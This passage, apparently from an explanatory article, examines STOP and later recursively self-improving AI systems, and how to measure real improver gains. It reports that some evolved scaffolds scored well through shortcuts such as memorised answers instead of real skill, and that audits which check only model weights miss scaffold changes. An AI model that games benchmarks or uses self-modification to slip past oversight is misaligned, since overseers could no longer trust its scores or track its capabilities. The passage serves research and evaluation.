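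Their other argument is that people can read a scaffold. Improvements to a language model are spread across billions of numbers, whereas an improver is a page or two of ordinary code. They cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that progress in scaffolding is easier to interpret than progress in the models. They concede that this could change if a later system also retrained the model as part of the loop, which was plausible because AI companies were starting to offer fine-tuning services.

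Even readable code can be misread. The paper's caption for the ten-round improver describes it as balancing "exploiting known good solutions" against exploring new ones, although the code never shows those solutions to GPT-4. The mistake is harmless, but it concerns a short program that the team had picked out as an example. A loop that produces thousands of programs would need automated checks, and a simple text search finds only the problems that its designers thought to look for.

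## What STOP shows about recursive self-improvement

### Three claims about self-improvement

A self-improving system might produce better output, get better at improving other programs, or get better at improving itself. Each needs its own measurement, and only the last makes the self-improvement recursive.

| Claim | What to measure | Evidence from STOP |
|---|---|---|
| Better output | The score of a program before and after an improver works on it | Parity programs scored higher |
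| Better improver | The scores of the programs that an earlier and a later improver produce from the same starting program | With GPT-4, the average rose over three rounds |
| Better self-improvement | The scores of the improvers that an earlier and a later improver produce from the same starting improver | None |

The meta-utility scores only downstream programs, so STOP provides no direct evidence that improvers get better at improving themselves. Rising scores do not establish this either, even though each improver wrote the next one, because both the improver and the code it has to improve change in every round. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two starting systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks better by 0.7, although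 the two are equally good. Conversely, gains can shrink even as improvers get better, because the code has less room for improvement.

A *same-start test* removes this ambiguity. The earlier and the later improver each work on a copy of the same program, with the same budget, and the experimenter compares the results. For STOP, one would compare

û(I₀(û, I₀, L)) with û(I₃(û, I₀, L)).

A test of recursive self-improvement could have the seed improver and the improver from the third round each rewrite the seed improver's source code, then compare the scores of the two rewrites. If the third-round improver's rewrite scored higher on average over several runs, three rounds of STOP would have produced a program that is better at improving improvers. The first round of every STOP run already provides the score for the seed improver's rewrite, so the test would have taken one extra round per run,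 or about 3,000 GPT-4 calls. Zelikman and colleagues did not report such a test.

Showing that self-improvement accelerates would require a series of such tests in which each new improver beats the previous one by a larger margin, so one positive result would not be enough.

### How often researchers run a same-start test

Among 26 studies that claim a better improver, Chen and colleagues found that STOP and three others tested improvers from the same start with matched budgets. Three more used the same start but did not state that the budgets matched. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps, but it does not isolate the improver's own contribution, because the two runs soon work on different code. Nine studies made other comparisons, and three made none.

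The audit's entry for STOP describes a comparison in which the seed improver and the self-improved improver worked on the same tasks from the same initial solutions. Each was therefore improving a downstream program, such as the parity solver, rather than an improver. This is evidence that STOP produced a better improver with GPT-4, but not that the new improver was better at self-improvement. The entry also lists the budgets as matched, although only their limits were equal.

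STOP's design is also unusual among better-known work. Chen and colleagues applied the same criteria to 20 studies that a 2026 survey by Hao Wu and colleagues selected as representative. Of the eight that claim a better improver, only STOP includes a same-start comparison.

Such tests do not always favour the newer improver. AIDE², a 2026 system, tries to improve AI research agents. Its developers compared an agent it had discovered with one that people had designed. Each agent served as the improver in three runs from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

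Scores that rise during a search are weaker evidence, because selection favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a loop accepts every new record score and the measurement errors are random, it will accept an average of 2.9 out of 25 proposals even when none is better than the original. Zelikman and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by scoring the improvers on parity instances that the search had not used.

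### How later authors describe STOP

The STOP paper is subtitled "Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation", but its authors do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement. Some later papers also describe it more narrowly. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, a design for software agents that can maintain and reproduce themselves, calls STOP "a minimal form" of the self-improvement loop and notes that the model's weights do not change. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, list STOP among systems that improve code while the model stays fixed.

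Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, cite STOP and two later systems as evidence that recursive self-improvement "is no longer speculative". They define recursive self-improvement as a system's ability to learn from its failures and improve the machinery that builds models, so that every later model benefits. STOP fits this definition only loosely, since it doesn't build models.

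### Does an unchanged model set a limit?

A common objection to systems like STOP is that the unchanged model's abilities limit what any scaffold can achieve. Tan and colleagues apply a similar argument to their own system, MetaRSI, even though it can also retrain its model. They argue that a loop that learns only from its own output can make better use of the abilities a model already has, but that new knowledge has to come from outside, such as from a test result, a document or a person. In STOP, it comes mainly from the utility function's scores.

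Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an unchanged model sets a limit in the end, but they argue that a system may improve a great deal before it gets there. They start from a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose that the quality of a system's work is a number between 0 and 1, that it starts at V₀, and that round t raises it by ηₜ. The gains cannot add up to more than the room that is left:

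η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

If V₀ is 0.6, for example, the total gain is at most 0.4, so no more than eight rounds can each add 0.05. The gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The same reasoning applies to any fixed ceiling below 1, but not to a ceiling that rises as the system changes.

Whether a scaffold can raise the ceiling is the disputed point. The argument of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues depends on two assumptions, neither of which they prove:

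- Rewriting the scaffold can extend the range of changes that the system is able to make, even if the model's weights stay the same.
- The weights W determine a maximum quality, V*(W), that the system cannot exceed with any scaffold the model can build.

If both hold, the system levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the model can take it further. Before it levels off, a new scaffold may allow improvements that the old one could not reach. In one of their examples, a coding agent writes a script for running tests in isolation, then in later rounds can use it to check fixes it could not test before. Similarly, a rewritten improver in STOP can assemble a program too long for a single GPT-4 reply.

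The ceiling may also be too high to matter in practice. A language model that samples its output at random gives almost any text some small probability, so with a reliable scoring function and unlimited attempts, even the seed improver would eventually find the best program that fits into one reply. For tasks like STOP's, the practical limit is how many attempts one can make, and a better scaffold can reduce the number needed.

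This matters for oversight because, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training. An auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss substantial changes to the scaffold between assessments.

Data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do not show whether an unchanged model causes gains to shrink over successive rounds. They gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues and found that the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. However, 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools show the same pattern, so an unchanged model need not be the cause. The researchers propose a more decisive experiment, which they have not run. It would keep the model fixed,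 add scaffold capabilities one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at all in many attempts.

In a 2026 study by Xue and Yang, a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat less flexible procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. The pattern resembles STOP's results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and suggests that a flexible scaffold helps only if the model is good enough to use it.

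### Later self-improving systems

Later researchers applied the idea to coding agents, which can read files, run commands and edit whole code repositories. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison let an agent edit its own code. Its score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, rose from 17% to 53%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also lets an agent rewrite its own code while the model stays fixed. STOP continues only from its latest improver, but the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents and can branch from any of them, so one bad change does not end the search. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

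The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding benchmarks to choose which agents to develop further, so, like STOP, it relies on the assumption that skill at the task goes together with skill at self-improvement. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2025 study of self-modifying coding agents cited by Chen and colleagues, found that an agent's benchmark score might not match how well its descendants performed.

*Hyperagents* (2026), also by Zhang and colleagues, combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes modifications in a single editable program, so the system can change its own procedure for making changes, as STOP can. Zhang and colleagues also moved their improved agents to new tasks, but they moved both together. Chen and colleagues did not count this as a same-start test, because a better task agent could explain the result.

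MetaRSI provides a clearer comparison. It can edit a system's training data, scaffold and model weights. Another component, which can itself be revised, decides which kind of change to make next. Tan and colleagues ran one period of improvement on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and then made two copies of the resulting system. With the same budget, the original improver raised one copy's average score across four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2.

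This result is good evidence for a better improver, although the budget for revising the improver was separate from the one the two copies shared. It is also closer to recursive self-improvement than STOP's comparison, because the model being improved also proposes the changes. However, the outcome measured was still a benchmark score, not the quality of the next improver. MetaRSI can also retrain its model, so the result does not show what scaffold changes alone can do.

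The gains shrank over time, even with further revisions to the improver. With those revisions, the gain per period fell from 7.2 points in the second period to 1.4 in the fifth. Without them, it fell from 4.9 to 0.7. Revising the improver made each gain larger and delayed the plateau, but did not prevent it.

Tan and colleagues also tested six leading models whose weights they could not change. Each model improved its own scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 over three periods, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The comparison was with the original scaffold, so it does not show how much the models would have gained from making more attempts.

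### Scaffold changes or extra attempts?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this question on the same benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They allowed each method five attempts per task and averaged the results for three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one condition, the agents had to judge their own work. In the other, they could use the benchmark's tests, and the table counts a task as solved if any attempt passed.

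| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Repeated revision of one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Repeated revision of a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both conditions, a simpler method did better than changing the scaffold. But extra attempts require more computation each time someone uses the system, whereas a good scaffold could be reused on new tasks without another search. So Wang and colleagues also developed a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and new scaffolds both averaged 63.2%.

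Results were better on long games, where agents had to work out unfamiliar rules and received detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, revising the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.8's score to 77.5, from 43.3 for repeated play with a fixed scaffold and the same budget. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive frames of a game. Wang and colleagues suggest that scaffolds matter less on Terminal-Bench because a basic one is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

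Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimated where the gains from scaffold changes come from. They compared each improved scaffold with the original scaffold given the same amount of computation, to see how much of the gain extra computation can explain. They also compared it with a version of itself without any shortcuts that an audit had found, such as memorised answers, to see how much of the gain depends on them.

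Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method tested, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on real improvement, since the audit may have missed some shortcuts. In an extreme case, a scaffold for a small model grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved every household task in the search set. It had stopped using the language model and followed fixed rules about where to find each object. In contrast, most of the gains on software engineering tasks remained after subtracting the effects of shortcuts and extra computation.

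STOP is less vulnerable to such shortcuts because GPT-4 does not see the downstream task when it rewrites an improver. The greater concern is that the gains may come from extra computation, since the transfer test did not control for the number of samples.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

Other evidence concerns AI research as a whole. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's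 gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both findings are about developing new models, which laboratories do with human researchers, new data and large amounts of computing power, whereas STOP rewrites a short program around a model that stays the same.
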